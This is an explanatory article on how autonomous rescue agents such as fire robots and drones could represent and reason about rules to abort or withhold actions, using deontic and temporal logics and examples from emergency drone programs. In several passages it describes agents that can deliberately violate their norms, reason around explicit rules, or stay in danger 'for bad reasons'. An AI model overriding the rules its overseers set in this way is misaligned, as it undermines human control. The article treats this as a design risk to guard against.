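# Norms and Permissible-Action Rules for Autonomous Agents in Emergency Operations

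## What a norm is and why emergency agents need them

In research on autonomous agents, a norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, must not or may do under specified conditions. An agent is any robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. Drones, ground robots and damage-assessment software already work at fires and after hurricanes, usually with people making the decisions. Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence study how such machines could apply rules of conduct themselves. Rules about when a rescue agent must turn back, and when it must not start, are among the most consequential.

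In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, a software agent acts as a fireman searching a simulated burning building. The victims have no flame-proof clothes, so they stay where they are until the fireman reaches them and leads them to the door. If the fire cuts off every path to the door, the fireman dies. The only norm is that firemen must abort the rescue when it becomes too risky.

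### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The rule to abandon the building is an obligation, so the fireman must leave once its condition holds. A prohibition rules an action out, such as entering a stairwell under a sagging ceiling. A permission leaves an action open, so the fireman may search the upper floor first, or not. Shea-Blymyer (2021) explains in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* that deontic logic, the family of formal logics that deal with these notions, usually defines all of them from obligation. If O p means "it ought to be the case that p", then p is forbidden when its absence is required (O ¬p) and permitted when its absence is not required (¬O ¬p).

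Many rule systems don't list permissions. Criado and colleagues assume that everything is permitted by default, with obligations and prohibitions as the exceptions. Their fireman therefore needs no explicit permission to open a door or to carry on at moderate risk. This default suits a rescuer, which will meet situations that nobody listed beforehand and might otherwise fail to act in them. However, it also permits the agent to enter any danger that the rule-writer forgot to prohibit.

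### Goals, norms and physical limits

Shea-Blymyer treats norms as separate from a system's mission; they modify and constrain how the system pursues it. In the fireman example, the goal is to get the victims out, and it would be the goal without any norm. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics work this way, since they forbid harm to people but don't give the robot a specific mission. Values differ from both goals and norms. The fireman gives its own life and the victims' lives equal weight, which ranks outcomes but does not by itself require or forbid any act.

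A collapsed staircase constrains the fireman agent differently from a norm. The agent cannot climb the staircase whatever it decides, but it can stay in a building that a norm obliges it to leave. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes physical constraints, which are inviolable, from norms, which an agent can violate, perhaps gaining by it and perhaps incurring a sanction. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because its brakes have failed. The distinction also matters for the choice of logic. If "the car stops at the sign" is written as a necessary truth, the car stops in every possible world, and the logic cannot represent the violation.

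*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes regimentation, which makes violating a norm impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects and sanctions violations. Under a regimented abort rule, a robot will leave even when one more minute would have saved somebody, but if the robot can break the rule, it may stay for bad reasons.

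### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Explaining how a norm changes what an agent does requires an account of how the agent decides. Much of this research uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, trace it to Bratman's account of human practical reasoning, which Rao and Georgeff adapted into a formal theory and an abstract interpreter for software. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment. Desires are the objectives it might pursue, with their priorities and costs. Intentions are the plans it is currently committed to. These terms are labels for stored data, and the model does not require a machine to feel anything.

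In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from new sensor input, then uses those beliefs and its current intentions to work out its options. A filter determines which options become intentions, and the agent picks an action that serves them. Existing intentions carry over into the next cycle, so a rescuer halfway to a victim does not replan from scratch every second. It must still be able to drop the plan when the beliefs behind it change.

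Criado and colleagues use a graded version, in which each belief, desire and intention has a value between 0 and 1. At one point, in a building called gateHouse, the fireman believes to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky. It gives itself a 50% chance of survival if it aborts. Because the nearest victim is far away, it estimates a 25% chance of saving one more victim if it continues. Its desires for its own survival and for the victims' survival both have a value of 1. Its current intention is to continue.

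That list contains no norms. An agent with only these components might leave the building because leaving looks prudent, but it does not represent leaving as *required*. Criado and colleagues therefore add two more stores to the model, one for the norms in force and one for those that currently apply to the agent, and let both influence the agent's desires.

### What makes emergencies hard for rules

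Rules are easiest to write for situations that someone can describe in advance, which is hard to do for a fire. The layout of the building and the positions of the victims differ from one rescue to the next, and a path that was clear when the fireman came in can be gone a few minutes later. Criado and colleagues object on these grounds to agents with a fixed decision procedure, which assumes that a designer could work out the best choice for every circumstance beforehand.

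The facts that do reach an agent may be wrong. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes an emergency call about an angry man waving a gun in the street. A police drone arrived before the patrol cars and showed that the man was holding a cellphone. The call alone would have triggered a rule with the condition "if the person is armed." An agent's information has larger gaps inside a burning building, where smoke hides the rooms, floors may be unstable and toxic gas can build up, as Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first* notes. A condition such as "too risky" would be vague even for an agent with perfect sensors.

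Many machines can safely stop when in doubt, but a rescuer that stops gives up on whoever is still inside. Even if one accepts the fireman's own numbers, they do not settle the matter, because they include no estimate of its chance of survival if it stays.

Real fire commanders sometimes face an easier version of this dilemma. At a Los Angeles fire, firefighters were ordered out after three hours, and a remotely operated robot called the RS3 went in instead (Route Fifty, 2020). Captain Eric Scott of the city's fire department explained that the department does not want crews in harm's way when walls or roofs may fail and nobody inside needs rescuing. Withdrawing under those conditions abandons no one, whereas the norm in the simulated case depends on risk alone and applies even with victims still in the building.

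An agent may also have to decide whose version of a norm to follow, because fire-rescue norms vary between regions and countries, and departments revise them. In an example from Criado and colleagues, a fireman agent hears from three experts, who could be its instructor, its boss at the station and the leader of its brigade. They rate the importance of the abort norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent combines the ratings but gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and arrives at 0.64, where a plain average would give about 0.58. This sensibly limits the influence of a careless expert, but it is less clearly sensible at a fire, where the expert who disagrees may be the only one who has just seen the roof.

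### Rules in the code and rules the agent can reason about

A machine can follow a rule without containing any representation of it. For example, a programmer could write a line of code that sends a rescue robot to the exit when the temperature passes a certain level. According to Criado and colleagues, early work on norms in multi-agent systems took this approach because its agents operated in closed, fairly static environments and shared one objective. Training can have a similar result. Shea-Blymyer describes a self-driving car that learns to obey traffic law from examples of driving. It is hard to locate the rule inside such a system, enforce it directly, or predict how new training data will change it.

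Criado and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from hard-coded rules. Circumstances change and make a programmed norm obsolete, and the agent may have to work with others that follow different norms. An agent that holds its norms as explicit statements can take in a new one, pass it on to another agent, and reason about whether it applies. A rescue robot on loan to a neighbouring region could therefore receive a new norm in a message instead of waiting for a programmer to add it.

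Explicit norms also let an agent detect that it is about to break one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several such designs, including Kollingbaum and Norman's Normative Agent Architecture, an extension of BDI. That architecture labels forbidden actions but keeps them as options, so the agent can deliberately violate a norm when norms conflict. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, leave the decision to a human controller, who sets how strictly the agent complies and can switch it to a riskier mode, for instance during a time-sensitive rescue. Their prototype simulates the agent's plans and is meant to help policy makers see the consequences of a policy before adopting it.

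A hard-coded rule still has advantages, because engineers can test it directly and the agent cannot reason its way around it. An agent with explicit norms has to recognise which norms are in force, accept them, judge whether they apply and decide whether to comply, and it can fail at any of these steps. Criado and colleagues add that most earlier designs assumed that the agent perceives its environment with certainty and that its actions have predictable results. They consider such designs unsuitable, or even useless, for agents with a physical presence in the real world. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to enter a burning building.

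### What machines do in emergencies today

The most common arrangement is a drone that arrives early and sends back pictures. Dallas has eight drone docks on fire station roofs. Police officers watch incoming emergency calls and decide which warrant a launch. They flew 2,083 missions within about three months of the program's start in May 2026. Sergeant Yancy Graves, who runs the program, told Police1 that the pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." Police1's *Dallas police, fire departments partner on new emergency drone program* (2026) reports that the drones fly ahead of fire engines to reported structure fires so that commanders can assess conditions before crews arrive. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) reports that Tucson's police and fire departments have started a similar service and expect a drone on scene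 within two to three minutes.

Such programs are spreading fast in the United States, where a drone flight beyond the pilot's sight needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received the necessary waivers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, although not all of them had launched a program. EFF sees a shift from human-operated to autonomous drones, but it mainly describes automation of the flight itself. In Dallas, at least, an officer still chooses which calls the drone answers.

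The ratio of people to machines is changing, though. DroneXL (2026) reported that twelve public safety agencies had approval for one pilot to operate up to four drones at once, but the announcement did not include the conditions of the waivers. A pilot flying four drones cannot watch each one closely, which strengthens the case for giving each aircraft its own rule about when to turn back. San Bernardino County's fire district in California has ordered five firefighting drones that a single pilot would supervise, with service to begin in 2027. AVweb's *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* notes that the department has released no operational results to show whether the fleet can meet its target of stopping 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet.

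Ground robots mostly go in first so that people know what conditions to expect. San Bernardino County (2026) reports that its robot dog can measure oxygen and detect toxic or explosive gas before personnel enter. Hyundai's firefighting vehicle, developed with South Korea's National Fire Agency, carries a water cannon and sends live video to crews outside, who use it to plan their entry. The manufacturer DEEP Robotics (2026) describes a similar role for its four-legged robots, but the "field validation" in its press release consists of drills and competitions.

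Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles department values its robots most for taking crews out of exposures they might not survive. This matters for the abort rule, which results from valuing the simulated fireman's life as highly as the victims'. A department that copied the rule into a robot would pull out a replaceable machine as early as it would a person.

Disaster responders have adopted drones faster than software that interprets drone imagery. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (2025) counts at least 16 disasters with documented drone use before Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and finds no sign that responders at any of them used a machine-learning system to assess damage from the imagery. A research team deployed such a system for those two hurricanes. According to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from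 sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), the researchers still had to oversee it manually.

In these accounts, people decide whether a crew goes in and give the order to pull it out. None describes a machine that has an abort norm and decides for itself whether to obey it. *The State of the Art in Ground Robotic Complexes for Automatic Fire*, a review of firefighting robots, lists greater autonomy under "meaningful human control" as a direction for future research.

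## The parts of a rule to abort or withhold an action

A fire commander can shout "everybody out", and the crew will know who should leave, which building, and roughly when they may go back in. A machine that applies an abort norm by itself needs all of that written down. Criado and colleagues write a norm as a list of seven parts, ⟨D, C, T, A, E, S, R⟩, and the rule for their simulated fireman reads:

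⟨O, abort(R), fireman, risky(R), fireExtinguished(R), –, –⟩

The R in brackets is a variable for a particular rescue. It is different from the last R of the seven, which is the reward.

| Part | Meaning | Fire-abort rule | Instance at gateHouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality (D) | Obligation (O) or prohibition (F) | O | O |
| Condition (C) | The action or goal that the norm controls | abort(R) | abort(gateHouse) |
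| Target (T) | The role that the norm binds | fireman | self |
| Activation (A) | What brings the norm into force | risky(R) | risky(gateHouse) |
| Expiration (E) | What ends its force | fireExtinguished(R) | fireExtinguished(gateHouse) |
| Sanction (S) | The penalty for violation | none | none |
| Reward (R) | The benefit of compliance | none | none |

The O obliges firemen to abandon a risky rescue, and changing it to an F would forbid them to. The target is a role, so the norm binds anyone working as a fireman, but a paramedic may stay. The two dashes mean that the norm sets no punishment for a fireman who stays and no reward for one who leaves. Viana and colleagues list nearly the same seven properties but add permission as a third modality, which Criado and colleagues omit because they treat permission as the default.

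### From the general norm to one rescuer in one building

The general norm binds nobody until its activation condition holds. When the fireman believes that gateHouse is risky and that it is on duty as a fireman, it replaces R with gateHouse throughout the norm, and the role with its own name. The result, shown in the last column of the table, is a norm instance that binds this fireman to abort this rescue.

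Criado and colleagues also require every variable in the other fields to occur in the activation condition, which catches a real mistake. If someone changes the obligation to "leave by exit X", the condition risky(R) identifies a building but no exit, so the fireman would have to leave by an unspecified door. The writer has to add the exit to the activation condition, for example as risky(R) ∧ nearestExit(R, X), where ∧ means "and". The agent creates one instance for every way of filling in the variables, so if the condition used openExit(R, X) instead, a building with two open exits would produce two obligations, and the fireman would have to leave by both.

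Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, tracks each instance of a norm separately and counts the norm as fulfilled only if every instance is fulfilled. For example, a fireman that left one risky building on Monday but stayed in another on Tuesday has not complied with the abort norm.

### When the duty to leave should end

The published rule comes into force when the rescue becomes risky but expires only when the fire is out, so it can last too long or end too soon. Suppose flames break into the fireman's corridor and the fireman has to leave. A crew outside then knocks down the flames on that side, making the corridor safe again. Because the far wing is still burning, the obligation as written still stands, and the fireman must leave behind victims it could now reach. The obligation can also expire while the building is still dangerous, because a fire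 that is out may have weakened the floors or filled the rooms with gas.

The flaw is milder in the software than in the rule as written. The fireman agent recalculates the instance's weight when its belief about the risk changes, so a duty to leave a building that now looks safe has little weight. But the agent deletes the instance only when it believes the fire is out. The published simulation was also unlikely to expose the problem, since a new fire breaks out at every step and the description includes no way to put one out.

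The norm to abort a rescue should expire when the risk falls, but going back in should require more than the risk dipping just under the level that sent the fireman out. Otherwise, a fireman near that level would turn back for the victims, meet slightly more smoke, and turn round again. The stricter condition, clear(R), might mean that the risk has stayed well below the abort level for several minutes.

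The published norm also has to do two jobs, getting the fireman out and keeping it out. It is easier to get the timing right with two norms:

Leave: ⟨O, outside(R), fireman, inside(R) ∧ risky(R), outside(R) ∨ clear(R), –, –⟩

Stay out: ⟨F, enter(R), fireman, risky(R), clear(R), –, –⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or". The duty to leave ends when the fireman gets out, or when the building becomes clear if that happens first. The ban on entering lasts until the building is clear, whether or not something is still burning. These rules are an untested suggestion in Criado and colleagues' notation, and someone would still have to define "clear" for a real building.

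### Stopping and not starting

"Leave" is an abort rule and "stay out" is a withholding rule. A fireman agent that does nothing breaks the first if it is inside, but complies with the second if it is standing at the door.

Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, makes a similar distinction for software that checks company procedures against the law. An achievement obligation must be met at least once while it is in force, whereas a maintenance obligation must be met throughout and often forbids starting something until an event occurs. In his example, from an Australian telecommunications code, a supplier must not begin credit action over a disputed amount while it knows that the customer's complaint is unresolved.

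*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) gives an exact test for an achievement obligation. For every state in which the trigger holds, the requirement must hold in that state or a later one, and the deadline must not have occurred before then. A fireman that has to leave between minutes 3 and 8, and gets out at minute 7, has complied. If a ban on entry then runs until minute 20, and the fireman steps inside for a few seconds at minute 12, it has violated the ban, even if it stays outside the rest of the time.

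An abort rule needs a start and a deadline. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each obligation both, and lets a writer leave either one open, but not both. In one of its hospital examples, a doctor must sign a report within 12 hours of the end of a patient's stay. An abort rule with an open deadline would be close to useless, because a fireman could comply by planning to leave eventually. The deadline should also run from the moment of danger, which nobody knows in advance. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) handles this by setting deadlines relative to activation and calculating them separately for each instance.

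Governatori calls an obligation *perdurant* if it remains in force after it is violated. An abort rule should be perdurant, because a fireman who has missed the deadline and is inside at minute 9 still needs to get out.

For a withholding rule, the important time is when the ban ends. The ban can last for a fixed period, until something happens in the world, or until the agent itself does something. Panagiotidi gives a firefighting example of a ban that ends with the agent's own action: "whenever there is a fire, call reinforcements before entering the building". She adds that a firefighter might reasonably deviate from it if the nearest station is so far away that help would come too late. Without any condition for resuming, a withholding rule stops the robot permanently.

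When the agent tests the condition also matters. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that serve six offices, under a norm that forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. With robots in offices a, d and e, the norm produces three instances, one for each occupied office, and the other three stay open. The norm is meant to prevent collisions, but it applies only to offices that are occupied before the move, so two robots could enter the same empty office at once and collide without violating it. Two rescue robots that reach the same doorway from opposite sides would have the same problem.

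### Timed rules in temporal logic

Software can check rules like these if someone translates them into a logic with operators for time. Panagiotidi uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which represents a course of events as a sequence of states, because existing planning and verification programs already work with it. The corrected abort rule, with a deadline of five steps, becomes:

G((inside ∧ risky) → F≤5 (outside ∨ clear))

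G means "in this state and every later one". The arrow means "if … then". F means "in this state or some later one" and is unrelated to the F for prohibition in the seven-part norm. The ≤5 limits F to the next five steps. The whole formula means that whenever the rescuer is inside and the situation is risky, within five steps either the rescuer is outside or the building is clear. A step is the move from one state to the next, so the designer has to decide whether five steps are five seconds or five minutes. Without the limit, an observer could never establish a violation, because the rescuer might still leave later.

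The withholding rule needs the operator U, "until":

G(risky → ((¬enter U clear) ∨ G ¬enter))

The sign ¬ means "not". The expression ¬enter U clear is true if the rescuer does not enter in any state before the building becomes clear. The standard definition of U also requires that the building eventually become clear. The last part, G ¬enter, covers the case in which it never does. Without this part, a rescuer that stayed out of a building until it burned to the ground would count as a violator.

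A ban for a fixed period is simpler. The formula G(lightning → ¬F≤30 launch) forbids a drone from launching within 30 steps of any lightning flash. A second flash 20 steps after the first extends the ban by 20 steps without any extra rule, because G applies the condition in every state.

There is some dispute about whether LTL suits norms at all. Governatori raised doubts in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), using privacy rules under which a court can authorise someone to collect personal data. His formalisation used F for permission, so that "permitted" became "will eventually happen", and a course of events in which somebody illegally collects medical data then satisfied every formula. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault, and that one can write the permission as a gap in the ban: in every state,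 either the court has authorised collection or nobody collects. For a drone at the edge of a closed airspace, the equivalent is:

G(enter → (open ∨ cleared))

The drone enters only if the airspace is open or it has clearance. A drone that has clearance but never enters satisfies this rule, as it should. The same drone would violate G(cleared → F enter), which requires every cleared drone to enter at some point.

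The reply seems right about that example, but it does less to answer *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021), which finds LTL limited when a program has to compute how the set of norms in force changes over time. An LTL formula sorts whole courses of events into compliant and violating ones, but a fireman agent in a corridor needs to know which norms bind it now. Panagiotidi therefore adds labels that mark each norm instance as active, violated, discharged or failed.

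### Permission and the closed airspace

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) distinguish weak from strong permission in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*. An agent has weak permission to do whatever the rules do not forbid. It has strong permission when a rule explicitly grants it, typically as an exception to a ban, as when a sign at a building site admits only authorised personnel. A rescue drone can act differently depending on which kind of permission its system relies on.

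In a hypothetical case, a drone is searching a flooded valley when its thermal camera picks up what may be a person on a roof. Ten minutes earlier, the authorities had closed the airspace over that part of the valley so that rescue helicopters could work there.

Criado and Such use the term "closed legal system" for one in which everything not forbidden is permitted, which in practice includes most actions. A drone following this rule stays out of closed airspace if it has received the closure notice. If a flood has knocked out the radio mast and the notice never arrived, the drone finds no ban and flies in among the helicopters without breaking its own rules.

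*Only listed actions are permitted.* Governatori and colleagues cite a section of Australian credit law that works roughly this way, barring anyone from engaging in credit activity without a licence. A drone whose list does not cover the closed block stays out even if it receives no notice of the closure, though the person on the roof must then wait until somebody extends the list. But if the morning's list covered the whole valley and nobody has withdrawn it, the drone still has permission to enter, so permissions need expiration conditions just as obligations do.

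*A ban with an explicit exception.* In the notation of Governatori and colleagues, the rules could be:

r1: closed ⇒O ¬enter

r2: closed, clearance ⇒P enter

r2 > r1

The arrow ⇒O means the conditions on its left normally create an obligation, and ⇒P means they normally create a permission. The last line gives r2 priority, so a drone may enter if it has clearance from whoever coordinates the helicopters, but not otherwise.

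If the writer forgets the last line, the two rules block each other for a drone with clearance. Whether the drone may enter then depends on the system's default, which the writer may not have considered. It may enter if the system permits actions by default, because nothing establishes the ban, but must stay out if the system forbids them by default.

Writing the exception as an obligation is a worse mistake. If r2 had ⇒O in place of ⇒P, a drone with clearance would have to fly in however low its battery was. Governatori and colleagues make this point with a sign that allows U-turns at a traffic light. If the sign were written as an obligation with priority over the usual ban, every driver who came to the light would have to turn round. Nobody can violate a permission, so clearance alone will never make a drone go and look at the roof, and the drone also needs a goal or a separate obligation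 to do so.

In airspace shared with crewed helicopters, it looks safer to forbid actions by default and issue short-lived clearances, provided that somebody can issue them quickly. Inside a burning building, permitting actions by default suits a rescuer better, so one agent could use different defaults for different kinds of action.

### Naming the fallback action

A ban on entering doesn't cover a drone that is already over the roof when the airspace closes. It needs an abort rule, and the rule has to specify whether the drone should hover, land or fly back, because "abort" alone doesn't identify an action.

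Hovering keeps the drone in the helicopters' way and drains its battery. Landing clears the airspace quickly, but in a flooded valley the drone may be lost in the water or come down on people. Flying back saves the drone and its camera if the battery lasts, but the shortest route may cross more of the closed block. A ground rescuer leaving on foot needs the way out to stay open, and will probably move more slowly with a victim. In their own case, Criado and colleagues have the fireman go to the door, though even that is far from safe.

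The condition field should therefore specify the action and when it applies. The drone, for example, might have to return home if its battery and an open route allow it, and otherwise land at the nearest site known to be empty. It would hover only while working out which is possible. The deadline must fit the action, since a drone may be able to land within five steps but not get home. Where only listed actions are permitted, the fallback must always be on the list. Otherwise, a drone caught by a sudden closure would have no permitted action, because staying in the air, landing and leaving would all be off the list.

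An abort rule doesn't help if it takes effect only after the fallback has become impossible, for instance because fire has cut off the door. It therefore needs a withholding rule that takes effect earlier and forbids the agent to go further in than it can get back from. A drone, for example, could be forbidden to fly past the point where its remaining charge, less a reserve, only just covers the flight home. A firefighter's turning point is harder to set, because the fire can block the way back.

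## What different deontic logics can say about aborting

Deontic logics supply rules of inference for working out what norms require when they apply together, and what a fireman should do after breaking one of them. A list of norms alone does not show either. The logics differ on what makes an action obligatory, and under some of them a fireman beneath a dangerous roof has no duty to leave.

### Standard deontic logic

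The best-known system grew out of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) explains it using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has ideal alternatives, in which everything is as it ought to be. The formula O p is true at a world if p is true in all its ideal alternatives.

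Let a stand for "the fireman aborts". Then O a means that the fireman aborts in every ideal world. The actual world need not be ideal, so the logic can represent a violation, where O a holds but the fireman stays inside. The fireman has permission to abort (¬O ¬a) if it aborts in at least one ideal world.

Two axioms matter here:

K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)

D: ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p)

Axiom K allows obligations to combine. If "if p then q" and p both hold in every ideal world, then so does q. Axiom D rules out contradictory obligations because it assumes that every world has at least one ideal alternative, and no world can satisfy both p and not-p. It also ensures that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so a fireman with a duty to abort has permission to abort.

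In this logic, "the fireman ought to abort" oddly implies that the fireman ought to abort or carry on searching, because any world in which it aborts is also a world in which it does one or the other. This is known as Ross's paradox, after an example about a letter that one ought to mail, and therefore ought to mail or burn. The conclusion is harmless as a statement about ideal worlds, but a program that treated it as a choice between two acceptable actions could keep the fireman in the building.

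### When the fireman stays

A more serious problem concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another obligation has been violated. The standard example, published by Roderick Chisholm in 1963, is about a man who ought to help his neighbours. A rescue can have the same structure. Suppose a fireman who leaves should not call for backup, because the call would needlessly send a second crew into danger. A fireman who stays should call, because he will need help. Let b stand for "the fireman calls for backup".

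| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O a | The fireman ought to abort |
| 2 | O(a → ¬b) | It ought to be that if it aborts, it does not call |
| 3 | ¬a → O b | If it does not abort, it ought to call |
| 4 | ¬a | It does not abort |
| 5 | O(a → ¬b) → (O a → O ¬b) | Axiom K |
| 6 | O a → O ¬b | From 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O ¬b | From 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O b | From 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O b ∧ O ¬b | From 7 and 8 |
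| 10 | ¬(O b ∧ O ¬b) | Axiom D |

Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other, although the first four lines describe a perfectly ordinary situation.

Dropping axiom D removes line 10, but the fireman still has a duty to call and a duty not to. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, the other rules of the logic then make everything both obligatory and forbidden, including setting fire to the stairs. If b and ¬b both hold in every ideal world, there are no ideal worlds, so every statement is trivially true in all of them.

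Rewriting the rules doesn't help much either, because each rewrite makes one of the four lines redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬a → b), the contradiction disappears, but the new line follows from line 1 alone. The fireman aborts in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if it does not abort" is trivially true there, and "if it does not abort, it sings" would be just as obligatory. If line 2 becomes a → O ¬b instead, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true.

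Pigozzi and van der Torre consider a version that makes both conditional rules necessary truths. The four lines are then consistent and independent, but they imply that the fireman ought to both abort and call for backup, the combination that the second rule was meant to prevent. Philosophers call such results the "pragmatic oddity". In the encyclopedia's example, someone who breaks a promise ought to keep it and also apologise for not keeping it.

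Putting times on the actions resolves some cases. If the deadline for leaving was minute 8 and the fireman is still inside at minute 9, it can no longer act on the duty to leave by minute 8, and only the duty to call remains. But backup takes time to arrive, so a fireman that has decided to stay ought to call before the deadline, while it can still leave.

### Obligations under a condition

Standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal ones and all the rest. Dyadic deontic logic, developed in the late 1960s, ranks them from better to worse. In the rescue, the ranking is:

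a ∧ ¬b > a ∧ b > ¬a ∧ b > ¬a ∧ ¬b

The best outcome is leaving quietly, and the worst is staying without telling anyone. The formula O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p, and it is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. q is unconditionally obligatory if it holds in the best worlds overall.

All four sentences are now true together. O a holds because the fireman aborts in the best worlds. O(¬b/a) holds because, among worlds where it aborts, those where it doesn't call are better. O(b/¬a) holds because, among worlds where it stays, those where it calls are better. The fourth sentence, ¬a, says that the fireman doesn't abort, which is consistent with the other three. Adding further fallback duties, such as a duty to sound an alarm if the fireman stays and its radio doesn't work, only requires a finer ranking of worlds.

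The drawback is that the fireman cannot derive O b, the instruction to call, from the conditional obligation O(b/¬a) and the fact that ¬a is true. O b is a claim about the best worlds overall, and in those the fireman has left and calls nobody. The logic therefore still yields O ¬b, an unconditional duty not to call, while the fireman is in the burning building. Adding a rule that derives O b from O(b/¬a) and ¬a would bring back the contradiction.

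A program can avoid this by asking only for obligations given the facts that can no longer change, but someone then has to decide which facts those are. Carmo and Jones distinguish two kinds of derived obligation, ideal and actual. The fireman's ideal obligation is to abort and not call, but given that it has decided to stay, its actual obligation is to call. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these should guide action, because nobody can satisfy both.

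Treating a machine's intention to disobey and stay as fixed is also suspect, because the machine can then always find a lesser duty to fulfil instead. It seems safer to count staying as fixed only when the exit is blocked or the deadline has passed, and to have the agent call for help early under a separate rule.

### What an agent can secure

Another drawback of ranking worlds, for a fireman, is that the best world may depend on luck. Logics of agency address this by separating what happens from what an agent brings about. The main family is STIT, short for "seeing to it that". The philosopher John Horty used it to build a theory of obligation he called dominance act utilitarianism.

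STIT represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a *moment*, and each complete path through the tree is a *history*. An agent at a moment has several available actions. Each action rules out some histories, and STIT identifies the action with the set of histories that remain possible. An agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history that its action leaves open. For example, a fireman who walks out of the door sees to it that he is outside. A fireman who stays does not see to it that the roof holds, because it collapses in some of the histories that staying leaves open.

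Each history also has a value. One action is at least as good as another if each of its histories is worth at least as much as every history of the other. It *dominates* the other if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. When other agents act at the same moment, the theory makes this comparison separately for each combination of their choices. An agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated action guarantees p.

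Suppose that the fireman has to choose under an unstable roof:

| Action | Roof holds | Roof falls |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 5 | 5 |
| Continue | 10 | 0 |

Continuing is worse than aborting in one case (0 against 5) and better in another (10 against 5), so neither action dominates the other and both are undominated. Continuing guarantees that the fireman stays and aborting guarantees that it leaves, so it has no duty to do either. It still has a duty to do anything that both actions guarantee, such as keeping its radio on, if both include that.

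These are the values in Horty's gambling example, as Pigozzi and van der Torre present it, in which someone can keep five dollars or gamble them to win ten or lose everything. They use it to show the problem with applying the older idea of obligation to actions. The best history is the one in which the gambler plays and wins, so it "ought to be" that the gambler plays. By the same reasoning, the fireman ought to continue because the best possible outcome is one in which the roof holds. Dominance removes this bad inference but gives the fireman no instruction.

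The odds make no difference to this result. If p is the probability that the roof holds, continuing has an expected value of 10p, which is above 5 when p is more than one half. A fireman who compared expected values would abort if the roof had a 10% chance of holding and continue if it had a 90% chance. Under dominance act utilitarianism, the fireman has no duty in either case, or even at a 1% chance. The fireman has a duty to abort only if no outcome of continuing is worth more than 5 and at least one is worth less. In a real fire there is nearly always some chance that staying turns out well, so a rescuer would rarely have a duty to leave under this theory. A risk threshold would have to be added to it.

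Choosing the values differently can produce a duty to abort. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) consider a self-driving car behind a slower one. Overtaking means entering the opposite lane and risking a head-on collision, so they rate every history in which the car stays behind above every history in which it overtakes, even safely. It follows that the car ought to stay in its lane. The designers had already weighed the risk when they assigned the values, so that judgment is not part of the logic.

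One strength of the approach in the same example is that nobody has to write a separate rule for what the car should do if it overtakes anyway. Overtaking brings the car to a new moment with new options, and the values there give it a duty to get back into its lane within two time steps. Shea-Blymyer shows that conditional obligations work too, using the example of a holiday cottage that should have no fence or, failing that, a white one. If leaving is worth 9, staying and calling 8, and staying silently 7, the fireman ought to leave, and it ought to call given that it stays.

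The account fails when the fireman cannot leave. If fire blocks every exit, the fireman stays in every remaining history. Every action then guarantees that it stays, so it has a duty to stay, and adding the original duty to leave produces a contradiction. The fireman still gets the useful instruction to call, because calling is the best action left. But the logic cannot express that the fireman ought to have been outside, which an investigator would want to know.

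Horty also has to settle how far ahead to look when evaluating an action. In an example he takes from Jackson and Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but, if he accepts, will never write the review. Accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing 0, and declining 5. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept because he could then write the review, while *actualists* hold that he ought to decline because he wouldn't write it.

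A firefighting robot at the door faces the same choice if it could go in, search one room and turn back, but would actually push on until the way out closed. It ought to go in if we judge by the best complete plan, but if we judge only the first step, the logic gives no duty either way, because going in leads to 10 or 0. I think designers should side with the actualists for machines, since they can test what a machine does at the point where it should turn back. They can then safely permit a robot that reliably turns back to enter buildings that a less reliable one should stay out of.

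### A set of driving rules under analysis

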